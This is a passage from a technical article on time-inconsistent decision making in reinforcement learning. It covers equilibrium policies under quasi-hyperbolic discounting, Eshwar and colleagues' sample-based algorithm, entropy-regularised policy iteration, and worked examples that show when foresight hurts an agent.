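Gan and colleagues' methods need a model of the environment. In 2024, Eshwar and colleagues published an algorithm that instead learns from sampled rewards and state transitions. They describe it as the first to do so for this kind of equilibrium. It searches for a stationary policy, which may be randomized.

The program keeps two tables. W(s, a) estimates the quasi-hyperbolic value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The other table, θ(s, a), holds a score for each action, and the policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^θ. In each round, the program does the following for every state and action:

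1. It observes the reward r and a next state s′.
2. It draws a next action a′ from the current policy, and looks up that action's reward r′ and estimated value W′.
3. It updates the value with a step size α: W ← W + α·[r − (1 − σ)γr′ + γW′ − W].
4. It updates the score with a step size β: θ ← θ + β·[W − the average of W in state s under the current policy].

The third step needs a correction because W′ gives r′ full weight, as the next self would. The present self weights r′ by σγ instead of γ, so the program subtracts the difference. The fourth step raises the scores of actions that look better than average.

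The ratio α/β must shrink to zero, so the values change much more slowly than the scores. This gives the policy time to concentrate on the actions that look best under the current values. In the two-state example, the values then drift towards those of always choosing whichever action currently looks better, moving on or taking the 2. That drift makes the other action look better, so the program ends up where the two actions tie, at the coin toss. With σ = 0.3, it instead settles on always taking the 2, which is then the only equilibrium.

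Eshwar and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. They prove that the values stay bounded and that if the values and the policy converge, the policy is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that the algorithm converges. Eshwar's later algorithm for precommitted agents does have a convergence proof.

The test used another shop with room for two items. An item costs 500 and sells for 900, keeping an unsold item costs 50 a day, and daily demand is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, repeated runs produced three different equilibria, and in all of them the shop places some of its orders at random. The table gives the value of each policy by the stock at the start of the day.

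| Policy | Empty shelf | One item | Two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the shelf every day | 1,228 | 1,728 | 2,228 |
| Best equilibrium found | 1,064 | 1,564 | 2,064 |
| Middle equilibrium | 1,053 | 1,553 | 2,053 |
| Worst equilibrium found | 1,041 | 1,541 | 2,041 |
| Naive shopkeeper | 831 | 1,331 | 1,840 |

Whatever the stock, every self would be better off if all selves filled the shelf every day than under any equilibrium. But filling the shelf every day is not an equilibrium, because a shopkeeper with an empty shelf who expects all later selves to fill it can gain 7.5 by ordering one item today instead of two. The shopkeeper therefore cannot sustain this policy, which is worth 1,228, and gets at most 1,064 in equilibrium. The naive shopkeeper chooses the smaller order every day and does worst.

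This is the strongest argument for commitment where commitment is possible. The two-state example is similar, because always moving on is worth more than the coin toss in both states.

### Adding a reward for randomness

Equilibria are hard to compute partly because the best action can change abruptly. In the two-state example, a tiny change in the values switches the agent from always taking the 2 to always moving on. *Entropy regularisation* smooths these changes by giving the agent a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The best response is then to choose action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the value of the action given what the later selves will do. A small change in Q then changes the policy only slightly.

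*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) uses this smoothness to prove that equilibria exist in a broad class of problems. These problems can have infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, and the agent's valuation can depend on the time and state from which it is judging, not only on delay. One round of policy iteration turns one set of values into another. Because this function is continuous and maps a suitable compact set into itself, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some values unchanged, and these belong to an equilibrium. Letting λ shrink to zero then gives an equilibrium, possibly a randomized one, for the original problem without the bonus.

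Their main conditions are that the discount weights have a finite sum, that rewards do not grow too fast from state to state, and that small changes in an action have small effects. The plain hyperbola 1/(1 + κt) fails the first condition, but the steeper version that Schultheis and colleagues use satisfies it. Cao and Wang also point out that an equilibrium without random choices may not exist even with finitely many states. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem if the policy may depend on the elapsed time. The task illustrates this, since it has several equilibria without random choices but none of them is stationary.

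Existence does not mean that a program can find the equilibrium. For convergence, Cao and Wang need further conditions, including that the discount function is an average of exponentials whose largest factor ρ is small enough. Policy iteration then multiplies its error by at most a fixed θ below 1 in each round, and the equilibrium is unique. After n rounds, the amount that any self could gain by deviating, in the original problem and relative to a weight for its state, is at most

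C · [λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1) · (initial error)], where θ = ρC₁/(λ(1 − ρC₀)),

and C, C₀ and C₁ are constants. The first term is the price of the bonus, and it shrinks with λ. But halving λ doubles θ, so a smaller bonus requires heavier discounting before the guarantee applies. In a test with six states, λ = 2.5, and an equal mixture of the factors 0.85 and 0.10, the error fell at a roughly constant rate per round.

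With weak discounting, the procedure can fail even when there is only one equilibrium. Cao and Wang's counterexample closely resembles the task. An agent in a bad state receives a penalty of 2 per step. It can accept an additional penalty of up to 4 for a chance of leaving, and accepting the full 4 makes leaving certain. Its discount function is an equal mixture of the factors 0.99 and 0.01, which is nearly the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

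Leaving at once costs 6. If the next self is sure to leave, staying one more step costs about 5, so the present self stays. But if later selves rarely leave, staying costs more than 50, so the present self leaves. Policy iteration therefore alternates between a policy that almost always leaves and one that almost never does. At the equilibrium, the agent leaves with a probability of about one half per step, but policy iteration moves away from the equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

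A fixed end may affect whether policy iteration converges. In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove that regularised policy iteration converges exponentially in a continuous-time setting, although individual rounds need not improve the policy. According to Cao and Wang, that result is for problems with a finite horizon and a randomly drifting state. Cao and Wang's counterexample has neither feature, so the two results are compatible.

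The theory behind the equilibrium methods covers very general problems, but the published tests use a handful of states or small simulated worlds. None is on the scale of the Atari games that Moghimi and colleagues used to test their precommitted agent.

### When foresight hurts

An equilibrium policy is most useful when nobody can enforce a plan. The agent can reconsider at every step and still find no reason to deviate, provided it expects its later selves to follow the same equilibrium. This also makes the approach suitable for programs that predict or assist people. Suppose Beth takes a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. A model of her has to include her own forecast of what she would do at the shop door. A precommitted model would predict that she takes the shorter route past the shop, because it assumes she will keep to her plan.

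Foresight does not always help the agent, however. Suppose an agent does an activity exactly once, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, but here the reward is immediate and grows with waiting: 4 at step 1, 6 at step 2, 10 at step 3 and 16 at step 4. The agent gives every delayed reward half weight (σ = 0.5, γ = 1).

The naive agent expects to wait for the 16, which is worth 8 to it in advance, so it passes up the 4 and the 6. At step 3 it takes the 10 instead of waiting. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 10 at step 3. At step 2 that 10 would be worth only 5 to it, so it would take the 6. At step 1 the 6 is worth only 3, so it takes the 4. It ends up with the smallest reward even though its reasoning is correct at each step. The naive agent gets more because its false belief that it will wait delays its choice. An agent that committed to waiting would get the 16.

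The sophisticated agent also needs to know its own future weights. Lattimore and Hutter assume that it knows the weights for every age at every time step, and Gan and colleagues assume that it knows all its future discount factors. A mistake about these can undo the benefit of planning around future choices. Suppose the agent in the task example discounts hyperbolically but believes that its later selves will discount exponentially with γ = 0.5. It expects the next self to do the task at once, so it leaves the task to that self. If it holds the same belief at every step, it waits until the deadline, as the naive agent does.

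If a program's discount function is fixed, the designer can supply the weights. Supplying them is harder if they change with training or depend on the state, as they do in Samiei and colleagues' agent. The hardest case is a program that models a person, because it has to estimate both how the person discounts and how well they foresee their own later choices.
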